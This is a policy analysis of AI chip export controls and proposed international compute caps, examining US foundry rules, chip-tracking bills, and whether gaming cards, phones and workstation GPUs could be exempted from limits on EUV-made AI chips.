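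Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his approval was the last needed to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the exclusion for gaming cards could still change. Another of the three would bar sales of Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months. Whether that ban covers the RTX PRO 5500, a Blackwell-generation product whose performance Nvidia has cut, depends on the bill's definitions.

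### Objections from Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page for the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. That slightly overstates what the bill does. The June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a lock tied to location or any physical change to the chip for location checks, but it leaves the department's other legal powers unchanged. The bill would therefore not lead to anything like a fixed set unless the department used those powers.

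The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's actions support his account. PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* that the company had already built optional location software for its AI GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use its tracking tool. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export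 compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises an objection that is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore may be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location doesn't show which. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses that problem through what exporters know about a data centre's customers.

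Beijing objects to the tracking itself. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that in summer 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Supporters can reply that timing a signal reveals nothing about the data on a chip and can't switch the chip off, but a Chinese customer would have to trust an American company's assurance that the software does nothing else.

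Western critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for a backdoor into encrypted communications. According to AI Frontiers, advocates answer that iPhones already have location functions. The comparison is fair technically, but people turn on those functions to find their own phones, whereas a tracked gaming card would report its owner's location for the benefit of export officials.

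Extending the checks to gaming cards would also produce far more false leads. When a tracked chip in a data centre stops responding, an inspector can ask the company that runs it. Gaming cards are in computers that are often switched off or offline, and their owners sell them without telling anyone. If Nvidia tracked a million RTX 5090s and 1 percent of them stopped responding, investigators would have 10,000 cards to look for, most of them probably broken or unused. A workshop in Shenzhen could hide its cards among these by keeping them offline.

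## How a foundry is told to recognise an AI chip

Trackers and locks go into finished chips, but a foundry has to decide whether it is making an AI chip earlier, when it accepts the order or ships the dies. An exemption from an EUV cap would have to work at the same stage. The customer sends the foundry a layout file, which shows where every transistor and wire goes. The foundry can tell from this file how big the die is and roughly how many transistors it holds, but not whether the chip will end up in a games console or a server. Even the chip's speed is hard to work out from a layout, as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged when it wrote its rule for foundries (BIS 2025). Some contracts also forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design.

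### The warning sign of 2023

The October 2023 export rule gave foundries a list of warning signs. One was the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a chip, or in a board or computer containing it. A foundry that saw both had to find out who would use the chip and for what, whatever speed the customer claimed. If doubts remained, it had to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

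This warning sign fitted the leading AI chips of the time. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, the H100 has 80 billion, and both use HBM. But BIS conceded in 2025 that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the export limits, and that the warning sign gave foundries no guidance on them. The AD104, the die in the RTX 4070 gaming card, has only about 36 billion transistors and no HBM, yet a data-centre card with the same speed would need a licence for China.

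The HBM half of the test had a different weakness, because a packaging company adds the memory after the foundry has made the die, and the customer often chooses that company. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have someone else combine them into a product that exceeds the export limits.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

The US has barred Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, from using TSMC since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made the main computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products and then passed them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

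According to the letter, the order was for roughly $500 million worth of wafers, and Huawei obtained millions of dies. These figures are consistent. At about $10,000 per 7 nanometre wafer, a common estimate, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. With about 90 large dies on each, that makes 4.5 million dies, some of them faulty. As of August 2026, TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and had stopped supplying other companies over similar concerns.

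Speed limits alone could not have prevented this, because TSMC depended on its customer for the speed and the intended use.

### Presumed to be an AI chip

BIS published its foundry rule on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. The rule covers all logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) from the 16 and 14 nanometre generations onwards. A foundry or packaging company must presume that such a chip exceeds the export limits and that its designer intends it for data centres. The second presumption matters most for consumer chips, because it removes their exemption until someone shows that the chip qualifies for it. Only foundries and packaging companies have to make these presumptions, so a company exporting finished graphics cards still uses the ordinary tests.

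There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer supplies a data sheet or other statement of the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, showing that the chip isn't in the top control category.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
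- A packaging company on a US government list attests to the same count. The list has 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

If none of these works, the foundry must treat the chip as a restricted data-centre chip.

The government vets each approved designer individually. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Microsoft and Sony. Companies headquartered in China can't join it, because BIS fears they would come under pressure to give foundries false information.

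Authorised designers are a temporary category for companies that the government has not yet vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and have no parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country. They fill in a questionnaire about their ownership and business, and every quarter the foundry tells BIS which of their restricted chips it sold and how many. Originally, designers could hold this status until 13 April 2026 without applying for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that, a designer must have applied for approval, and its status ends 180 days after it applied, which is late June 2027 for a company that applies on the last day.

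The transistor limits rise over time, but only for chips without HBM:

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like a mistake. Under the literal wording, the limit would fall back to 30 billion for that year, although BIS presumably meant 35 billion to apply until 2029. BIS's February 2025 correction, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), repeats the gap. It also repeats a clause under which foundries must presume that chips *below* the limits are restricted, the opposite of BIS's explanation of the rule.

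Foundries can count transistors in two ways. The quick way is to multiply the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This overstates the total, because no design is packed that tightly everywhere. If the result is too high, the foundry can use design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

The processor in Microsoft's Xbox Series X console measures 360 square millimetres, and TSMC's 7 nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. The quick method multiplies these figures and gives almost 33 billion transistors, which is over the limit. Microsoft reports 15.3 billion, so the chip is well under the limit once someone examines the layout.

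### Which consumer chips pass

The table applies the limits to chips whose makers have published a transistor count. None of the consumer chips uses HBM.

| Chip | Product | Transistors | Passes by transistor count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox Series X processor | Games console | 15.3 billion | Yes |
| A17 Pro | iPhone 15 Pro | 19 billion | Yes |
| M4 | Mac mini | 28 billion | Yes |
| AD104 | RTX 4070 gaming card | 35.8 billion | From 2029 |
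| AD103 | RTX 4080 gaming card | 45.9 billion | No |
| AD102 | RTX 4090 gaming card | 76.3 billion | No |
| H100 | Servers | 80 billion | No |
| GB202 | RTX 5090 gaming card | 92.2 billion | No |
| M3 Ultra | Mac Studio desktop | 184 billion | No |

Phone chips are under the transistor limit for now, but not by a wide margin. Apple's phone chips went from 11.8 billion transistors in 2020 to 19 billion in 2023. At that pace, the A20 Pro of 2026 would have about 31 billion, slightly over the 2026 limit but under the 2027 one. Apple is an approved designer, so its chips don't have to meet the limit.

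For large chips, transistor count does not indicate AI capability. The M3 Ultra has more than twice as many transistors as the H100, yet even its faster successor, the M5 Ultra, has an estimated TPP of only about a sixth of the H100's, because CPU cores, caches and other components take up much of an Apple desktop chip. The GB202 gaming die also has more transistors than the H100. A foundry that knew only the transistor count would have to treat the chips in the Mac Studio and both top gaming cards as AI server chips.

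For these chips, the foundry therefore has to rely on what the designer tells it, and what the designer must state differs by chip. Apple only needs to state the M3 Ultra's speed, assuming it is as far below the limits as these estimates suggest. The RTX 4080 is fast and dense enough for the top control category, so Nvidia must also state that the chip isn't for data centres. TSMC can't check the intended market from the layout.

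For the AD102 even that statement isn't enough, because TSMC ships the dies before anyone has sorted them into RTX 4090s, which are restricted even as gaming cards, and RTX 4090 Ds, which are not. If Nvidia can't vouch for all of them, TSMC can still use a licence exception for manufacturing to send them to a private packaging company with no headquarters or parent in an embargoed country or Macau. The design must also come from an approved or authorised designer. The exception is meant to keep production moving, so it covers H100s as well as gaming dies. The ordinary export rules apply again when Nvidia sells the product.

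In practice, the foundry rule does more to separate trusted customers from others than to separate AI chips from consumer chips. That suits an export control, which aims to keep chips away from particular buyers. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is also the most trusted kind of customer under this rule.

### AI chips small enough to pass

BIS wrote that a chip under the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. The H100 gives reason to doubt this. It has a TPP of 15,832 from 80 billion transistors, so a chip with the same mix of circuits and just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, which is above even the limit for gaming cards. On the older 7 nanometre process, a chip with as many transistors and the A100's mix of circuits would have a TPP of about 2,800 and a performance density of 6.0, which is also enough to require a licence if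 the chip is for data centres. The 30-billion limit allows both chips to have HBM.

Such a chip would still be illegal to export to China without a licence, because a low transistor count only overcomes the presumption and doesn't change the chip's speed. But a foundry that had counted the transistors correctly would have met its duty under the presumption and might never learn the speed.

The rule adds up transistors within a package but not across packages, so a designer could also divide a large processor among several packages and connect them on a board. In 2023, BIS had dealt with small chips in finished products by limiting performance density. A transistor count provides no such safeguard, because a die full of AI circuits and a die full of CPU cores can have the same number of transistors.

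This seems to have mattered in practice. Some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7 nanometre process until November 2026, according to a source quoted in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters couldn't establish under what arrangements TSMC made those chips, so it isn't certain that they passed by transistor count.

### Doubts about whether the rule still applied

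The foundry rule's presumption classifies a chip as restricted, but a foundry needs a licence only if restricted chips require one for that destination or customer. The rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for a worldwide licence requirement, and the Trump administration had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could therefore argue that it was free to ship unpackaged dies to an unvetted designer outside China, including one that secretly worked for Huawei.

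Lawyers and officials disagreed about whether foundries still had to make the additional checks. In mid-2026 the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) wrote that the foundry rule remained in effect. Quartz (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the checks were no longer required. The loophole "remains open today", according to a letter of 17 July on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

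In August, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, asked BIS to confirm that the requirement still applied, but wrote that to his committee's knowledge TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. His statement is some evidence of compliance, though not of enforcement. He also asked whether BIS had found any chips diverted because a foundry ignored the rule, but named no such case himself.

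### Chinese designers lose the transistor count

The Bureau of Industry and Security ended most of this uncertainty on 19 November 2026, when it formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to overcome. The foundry rule remains in force as of December 2026.

이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, explains the change for the Korean chip industry. Foundries and packaging companies can no longer use a transistor count for designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, China, other countries of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The change aims to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in South-East Asia to order AI chips divided into pieces below the limit. Only the designer's statement remains, and a Chinese company cannot become an approved or authorised designer, so it needs a licence,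 or an exception that covers it, for every logic chip of the 16 nanometre generation or newer.

According to The Straits Times, TSMC responded immediately by ordering a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. It generally limits affected customers to 28 and 40 nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. It also looks more closely at their parent companies, main shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in the United States, Europe or Japan.

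Industry had wanted a clearer test, and BIS said the 2025 rule was partly a response to requests for detailed guidance. The main objection in late 2026 is that the stricter version catches too many harmless chips. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, describes a threat to chips for phones, televisions and cars, some made on processes more than a decade old. 이 reports concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies could lose business, because small designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor count. Morrison Foerster says companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

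The rule is now far from a test of AI capability, as a phone processor from the Chinese company Xiaomi shows. The XRING O1, which TSMC makes on a 3 nanometre process, has 19 billion transistors, as many as Apple's A17 Pro. Until 18 November 2026, a trusted packaging company could clear the chip by counting its transistors. Now a foundry must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip, while Apple can clear a desktop chip almost ten times as large with a data sheet.

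## Exempting consumer chips from a cap on EUV machines

The foundry rule can rely on trusted designers because it aims to keep chips away from particular buyers. An EUV cap would limit how much computing power the world builds, whoever buys it, so a designer's trusted status wouldn't justify an exemption. A GB202 die made for Nvidia adds as much computing power as one made for an unknown shell company.

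No published proposal seems to combine a numerical cap on EUV machines with an exemption for consumer chips. The closest are draft agreements that would limit chip production or large groups of chips.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Puro-2B and Pluralis-8B, the two largest of the gaming-card runs described earlier, would have needed approval.

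To enforce these limits, inspectors would monitor every "covered chip cluster". A group of AI chips is covered if it has more computing speed than 16 H100s (a TPP of 253,184) or more memory (1,280 GB). Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if their machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a smaller group of chips would take. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. They also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the thresholds should exclude most household use, and puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That range fits gaming PCs, since by TPP an H100 is 3 times as fast as an RTX 4090 and 8.5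 times as fast as an RTX 4070. The gap is larger for a Mac mini, whose M6 is about one-seventeenth as fast as an H100.

The draft uses clusters because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, there is no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips. Its definition of AI chips includes neural engines and may include any hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Read literally, the draft could cover a school where 338 people carry an iPhone 18 Pro, or an office with three 512 GB Mac Studios. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition to an annex, whose drafters would presumably exclude phones but would have to do so explicitly.

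The cluster test also doesn't work at a foundry, because a die on a wafer doesn't belong to a cluster yet. The draft lets the coalition's governing council limit how many AI chips are made each year, so that no country can build up enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead. For this limit, Scher and colleagues go back to sorting chips by type. They write that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and matrix-multiplication circuits. That is true of the H100, but the RTX PRO 5500 has no HBM, and every recent GeForce card has matrix-multiplication circuits.

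The draft has the same difficulty with EUV machines, which it would monitor but not cap. Member countries would need the council's unanimous consent to transfer equipment for making AI chips to one another, but they could freely transfer equipment for making other advanced chips. An EUV machine fits both categories because it can be used to make both kinds of chips. If the stricter provision applies, as it presumably does, the council could also block machines that a country wanted for phone chips.

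Member countries could trade non-AI chips freely among themselves, but selling any chip of the 28 nanometre generation or newer to a country outside the agreement would require authorisation. The agreement might therefore be worse for phone buyers in non-member countries than for gamers in member countries.

### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two include caps on chip production: the MIRI draft and a 2025 framework for a global "pause button" on computing power. Most of the others concentrate on monitoring existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and CPUs from their analysis, and say further research is needed on whether such chips could be used to break an agreement.

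Some of the eight set much higher limits than MIRI. *A Narrow Path* (2025) would require a licence from 10¹⁷ operations per second (roughly 100 H100s at 16-bit speed), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) from 10¹⁸ (roughly 1,000). Hardly any household would come near either limit, but a company could put several hundred gaming cards in a room without a licence. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), described its cap as a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

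AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario, has the most explicit treatment of phones and laptops. It recommends a "Plan A" for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, chip factories could sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and both the United States and China would send auditors, according to *Introducing Plan A* on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The plan also limits the growth of computing power through tradable permits and pays the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about it.

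Consumer devices would at first be exempt from these controls. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. No government could enlist that many in secret. If consumer hardware output were on course to roughly double from its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, governments would introduce tradable permits for consumer chips, make companies redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI, or both. Redesigned chips would need no permits.

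The estimate of 5 to 10 percent is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts devices of all kinds. An RTX 5090 has about 24 times the TPP assumed earlier for an average new iPhone. The 13 million RTX 4090s that might match one of the largest training runs of late 2026 are well under 1 percent of the world's phones and computers. The 13 million figure ignores losses from slow connections, and collecting that many cards would be very hard to hide. Still, a government would learn more by tracking a few models of graphics card than the total number of devices.

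*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that stopping the production of new AI chips would be simple and that tracking them would have few side effects. It describes AI chips as typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than standard computers, but that comparison is with consumer CPUs and leaves out graphics cards, which are the hard case.

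### Wafers instead of machines

A cap that exempts consumer chips would have to measure how EUV machines are used, not just how many exist, because the same machine may print server chips one day and phone chips the next. A foundry could get a yearly quota of wafers for AI chips and print as many exempt wafers as it liked, while inspectors compared its reports with the machines' records.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a rough idea of one EUV machine's capacity. The machine exposes about 160 wafers an hour and runs 84 percent of the time. An advanced wafer needs about 20 exposures, so one machine can handle roughly 60,000 wafers a year. These figures are from around 2022, and newer machines are faster.

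If a phone chip measures 100 square millimetres, about the size of Apple's recent ones, a wafer fits around 640 of them. The 230 million iPhones assumed earlier would then need 360,000 wafers a year, enough to occupy six EUV machines full-time. If a foundry used the same wafers for H100s, it would get about 23 million dies, including defective ones. That is more than the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that existed worldwide, according to the Epoch AI data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

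An exemption for phones would therefore preserve the kind of spare capacity that MIRI's production limit should prevent. Switching a foundry from phone chips to AI chips would require new masks and take several months, and HBM and advanced packaging would run short long before 23 million H100s were finished. Only three companies make HBM, and TSMC does most of the packaging for the leading AI chips. An agreement that exempted phone wafers would do well to put its strictest limits on HBM and advanced packaging, which phones can do without.

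### Where the line would fall

The next table applies four possible exemptions to real chips. "Market" exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres. "Speed" exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800. "Speed and density" exempts chips with a TPP below 1,600, and those below 4,800 if their performance density is under 5.92. "Memory and links" exempts chips without HBM that have at most 32 GB of memory and no link faster than a PCI Express slot. The last column gives the smallest number of chips that would exceed either the speed or the memory limit in MIRI's cluster test, which exempts no type of chip.

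| Chip | Market | Speed | Speed and density | Memory and links | Chips in a covered cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A20 Pro, iPhone 18 Pro | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | 107 (if 12 GB each) |
| RTX 4070, gaming card | Exempt | Exempt | Capped | Exempt | 107 |
| RTX 5090, gaming card | Exempt | Capped | Capped | Exempt | 38 |
| RTX PRO 5500, workstation card | Exempt | Exempt | Capped | Capped | 16 |
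| M5 Ultra, 512 GB Mac Studio | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Capped | 3 |
| L40, server card | Capped | Exempt | Exempt | Capped | 27 |
| H20, server chip | Capped | Exempt | Exempt | Capped | 14 |
| H100, server chip | Capped | Capped | Capped | Capped | 17 |

The entries for the RTX PRO 5500 assume a TPP of 4,750, and those for Apple's chips use the estimates given earlier. The phone chip and the H100 are the only chips whose status does not depend on which of the four exemptions is used.

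### Intended market

Exempting chips by the market they are sold in would, in principle, burden ordinary buyers the least, since every phone, gaming card and Mac would qualify. But a foundry can't apply this exemption to a wafer of AD102 dies, because the dies may go into either gaming cards or server cards. The designer would have to declare in advance how many dies would go into exempt products, and an auditor would check the declaration against sales some months later.

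Nvidia would probably respond by selling more AI hardware as workstation cards. Chinese companies have already ordered millions of one such card, the RTX PRO 5500, for AI. To reject the workstation label, an auditor would have to look at who was buying the cards, and the exemption would then depend on how the cards were used.

Price isn't a reliable guide either. Astral Codex Ten correctly reassures readers that a device costing less than $40,000 doesn't contain a chip like the H100, but three or four RTX PRO 5500s, at $11,400 each, match an H100's arithmetic performance.

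### Speed, with or without density

Speed is easier to verify because a laboratory can buy a card and test it, but the regulator would first have to decide whether to limit the speed of the finished card or of the chip inside it. Nvidia's GB202 chip has a TPP of 4,750 in the RTX 5090 D and 8,000 in the RTX PRO 6000. If the limit of 4,800 applies to finished cards, Nvidia can meet it by restricting the tensor cores after the foundry has made the chip. If it applies to the chip's full speed, every GB202 counts against the cap, including those in gaming cards that Nvidia has slowed down.

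A designer of AI chips would probably respond by designing smaller dies. Four dies, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of just under 4,000, together match the computing power of an H100, and a packaging company can join them with fast links. Inspectors would therefore have to check packaging plants as well as foundries.

At first, gamers would lose only the top graphics card. A lower limit of 1,600 would make it harder for AI chips to qualify for the exemption, but the $599 RTX 4070 and the Mac Studio would also exceed it. If phone chips keep doubling in speed every three years, they would reach 1,600 around 2030.

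A limit on performance density is useful here in a way it isn't in an export rule, because it caps how much computing power each exempt wafer can provide. A wafer holds about 52,500 square millimetres of large dies. At a density just under 5.92, its total TPP is at most 311,000, or about 20 H100-equivalents. The same wafer would hold about 63 H100 dies. A company that used the exemption to make AI chips would therefore need about three times as many wafers for the same computing power, and a lot more electricity.

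That would make cheating expensive, but it wouldn't limit the amount of cheating as long as exempt wafers are unlimited. The H20 would be exempt, and AI companies could order as many chips of that kind as the foundries could make. Meanwhile, the cap would cover the RTX 4070 and every faster gaming card. A density test alone would also capture the A20 Pro, a phone chip. Its estimated TPP of 750 on roughly 100 square millimetres gives a density of 7.5, higher than the A100's, and it is exempt only because the cap applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

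### Memory and interconnect

Limits on memory and links more closely match what makes a chip useful for large models. They cover every server chip in the table and the RTX PRO 5500, but none of the gaming cards.

A foundry could check whether a chip has connections for HBM or NVLink, because these take up recognisable areas on the die and nobody can add them afterwards. But the amount of ordinary graphics memory depends on the board, so a memory limit would need inspectors at board makers, and they would still miss the memory that Chinese workshops add after sale.

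Chip designers would respond to the exemption by making large numbers of inference chips without HBM or fast links. Exempting chips locked to a small, fixed set of partner chips would invite the same response, because the lock would hinder training more than inference.

People who run AI at home would lose the most, while most gamers would hardly notice. The cap would cover the Mac Studio, the Ryzen AI Halo and Nvidia's DGX Spark, which appeal to home AI users because of their large memory. Film editors and engineers who need a lot of graphics memory would also lose out, although their work doesn't involve language models.

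### No exemption, and limits on clusters

A government could avoid classifying chips by counting every wafer against the cap. Phone companies, gamers and AI companies would then bid for the same wafers. A rough way to guess who would win is to multiply the price of the finished product by the number of dies on a wafer:

| Product | Price | Dies per wafer | Sales per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $30,000 | 63 | $1.9 million |
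| RTX PRO 5500 | $11,400 | 70 | $800,000 |
| Expensive phone | $1,000 | 640 | $640,000 |
| RTX 5090 at launch price | $1,999 | 70 | $140,000 |
| Cheap phone | $200 | 640 | $130,000 |

These figures include memory, screens and everything else in the product, so they aren't profits. But a phone maker can't sell a phone without its processor and would pay a lot for that chip. In an auction for wafers, makers of expensive phones would probably still get them. Makers of gaming cards and cheap phones would be outbid first, except for those whose phones use older chips that don't need EUV.

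The other version of this approach leaves production alone and regulates only large clusters, as most of the MIRI draft does. Nobody has to judge what a chip is for, and a gamer with one RTX 5090 is far below the limit. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B on 24 RTX 5090s, about 10 H100-equivalents, which the draft would have left unmonitored. With 96 cards, they had about 41 H100-equivalents and would have had to admit inspectors.

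Such a rule gives chip designers little reason to change their products, but it gives buyers a reason to divide their cards among several buildings. A group of fifteen RTX PRO 5500s would stay just under the memory limit and take about 26 days to do 10²² operations and seven years to do 10²⁴, on the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for the H100. To stop people from linking such groups over the internet, the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also restricts research on decentralised training that would make superintelligence possible outside monitored facilities. Pluralis would probably have to stop, whatever hardware its volunteers owned.

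Finding the clusters is the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run and cool about 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with all their equipment. Gaming and workstation cards are somewhat easier to find because they need more power for the same work. Ten megawatts can supply about 16,700 RTX PRO 5500s at 600 watts each, which together can do as much arithmetic as 5,000 H100s. That is still more than 300 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

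### Three million exempt cards

Suppose a cap exempts workstation cards, and Nvidia makes three million RTX PRO 5500s a year, the most it can reportedly produce in 2027. A wafer fits about 70 GB202 dies:

3,000,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 43,000 wafers

One EUV machine could expose the wafers for these cards in about nine months, assuming every die is usable. If a fifth of the dies had too many flaws even for a card with some blocks switched off, the cards would take 54,000 wafers, which is still less than a year's work for one machine.

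If each card has a TPP of 4,750, their combined arithmetic is:

3,000,000 × 4,750 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 900,000 H100-equivalents

The next table repeats the calculation with measures other than TPP, assuming the card has the same 128 GB/s PCI Express 5 connection as other GB202 cards.

| Measure | Three million cards, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Link to other chips | 430,000 |
| TPP | 900,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.25 million |
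| Amount of memory | 3.15 million |

The figure of 900,000 H100-equivalents is too high for training a large model. The cards would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, because their links are a seventh as fast as the H100's, and the losses grow with the number of cards. Splitting a model among more than three times as many chips as with H100s also adds data traffic and hardware failures. The cards would also have many owners. A company that got a tenth of them would have 90,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, and less in practice.

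The memory rows suggest that the figure may well be too low for inference, including the inference done in reinforcement learning. The calculation also assumes that Nvidia's restriction on the tensor cores stays in place. If owners removed it and the cards ran like the RTX 5090, three million of them would equal about 1.3 million H100s by TPP.

Plan A estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of the 20.2 million existing AI chips, which would leave about 300,000 untracked. If an H100 is taken as the typical chip, each year's three million exempt cards would add roughly three times as much untracked computing power as those 300,000 chips.

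### Arguments for and against

Hardly any of the billions of people who own phones could help train a frontier model, but a cap without an exemption could make all of them pay more. Such a cap would also be hard to pass. According to Astral Codex Ten, one of the most common objections to Plan A was that regulating chips would lead to a surveillance state. The blog replied that nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. That reply is convincing only if the plan doesn't restrict those devices. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

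Supporters of an exemption can add that consumer chips are bad at training large models unless someone gathers thousands of them in one building, where inspectors could find them.

Opponents of an exemption can point to the series of products that Nvidia built to fit just inside the US export limits. Only Chinese customers had a reason to want those products, but a worldwide cap would give every AI company the same reason. Demand may therefore be much larger than the six million cards that Chinese customers ordered. Exempt chips would also become more valuable as the cap on AI chips tightened.

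Exempting consumer chips may not protect gamers. If AI companies can buy exempt cards, they will outbid people who want them for games. US law allows Nvidia to sell RTX 5090s to Americans, but the card still became scarce and expensive while Nvidia prepared a workstation card with the same die.

This last objection is strong for graphics cards but weak for phones. An AI company has little use for a phone chip, even one sold without the phone, because its memory is slow and it is hard to connect to other chips. Almost all the political value of an exemption comes from phones and ordinary laptops, while large graphics dies and desktops with a lot of memory create almost all the risk. An exemption that stopped at a TPP of about 1,600, for instance, would keep most of the benefit but put gamers in competition with AI companies.

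### Scheduled limits and a register of bulk buyers

A compromise would exempt gaming cards too, revise the limits on a schedule and register anyone who buys many cards. The US foundry rule already has a schedule for its transistor limits. Publishing the schedule in advance helps designers, who plan chips years ahead, but it also lets them design chips around the coming limits.

It is harder to say which way the limits should move. Consumer chips get faster, so a fixed limit would cover more of them every year. But training methods also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep up, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to shrink to about 5 after one year and 0.2 after four. The four-year figure is a TPP of about 3,100, the speed of a single RTX 4080. This is one reason why the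 MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods as well as hardware. Unless such restrictions or something else slows the improvement in training methods, no schedule of limits can both protect gamers and hold back AI for long.

The draft would also let the head of its technical body change the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so a change that hurt Nvidia or a Chinese phone maker might not last long.

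Registration addresses how many chips one buyer has, which limits on single chips can't do. Scher and colleagues suggest "reasonable" efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which is three RTX 5090s or four RTX PRO 5500s. They considered registering all such sales but thought it unnecessary because they expected few chips to remain outside known clusters. Millions of exempt cards a year would undermine that expectation.

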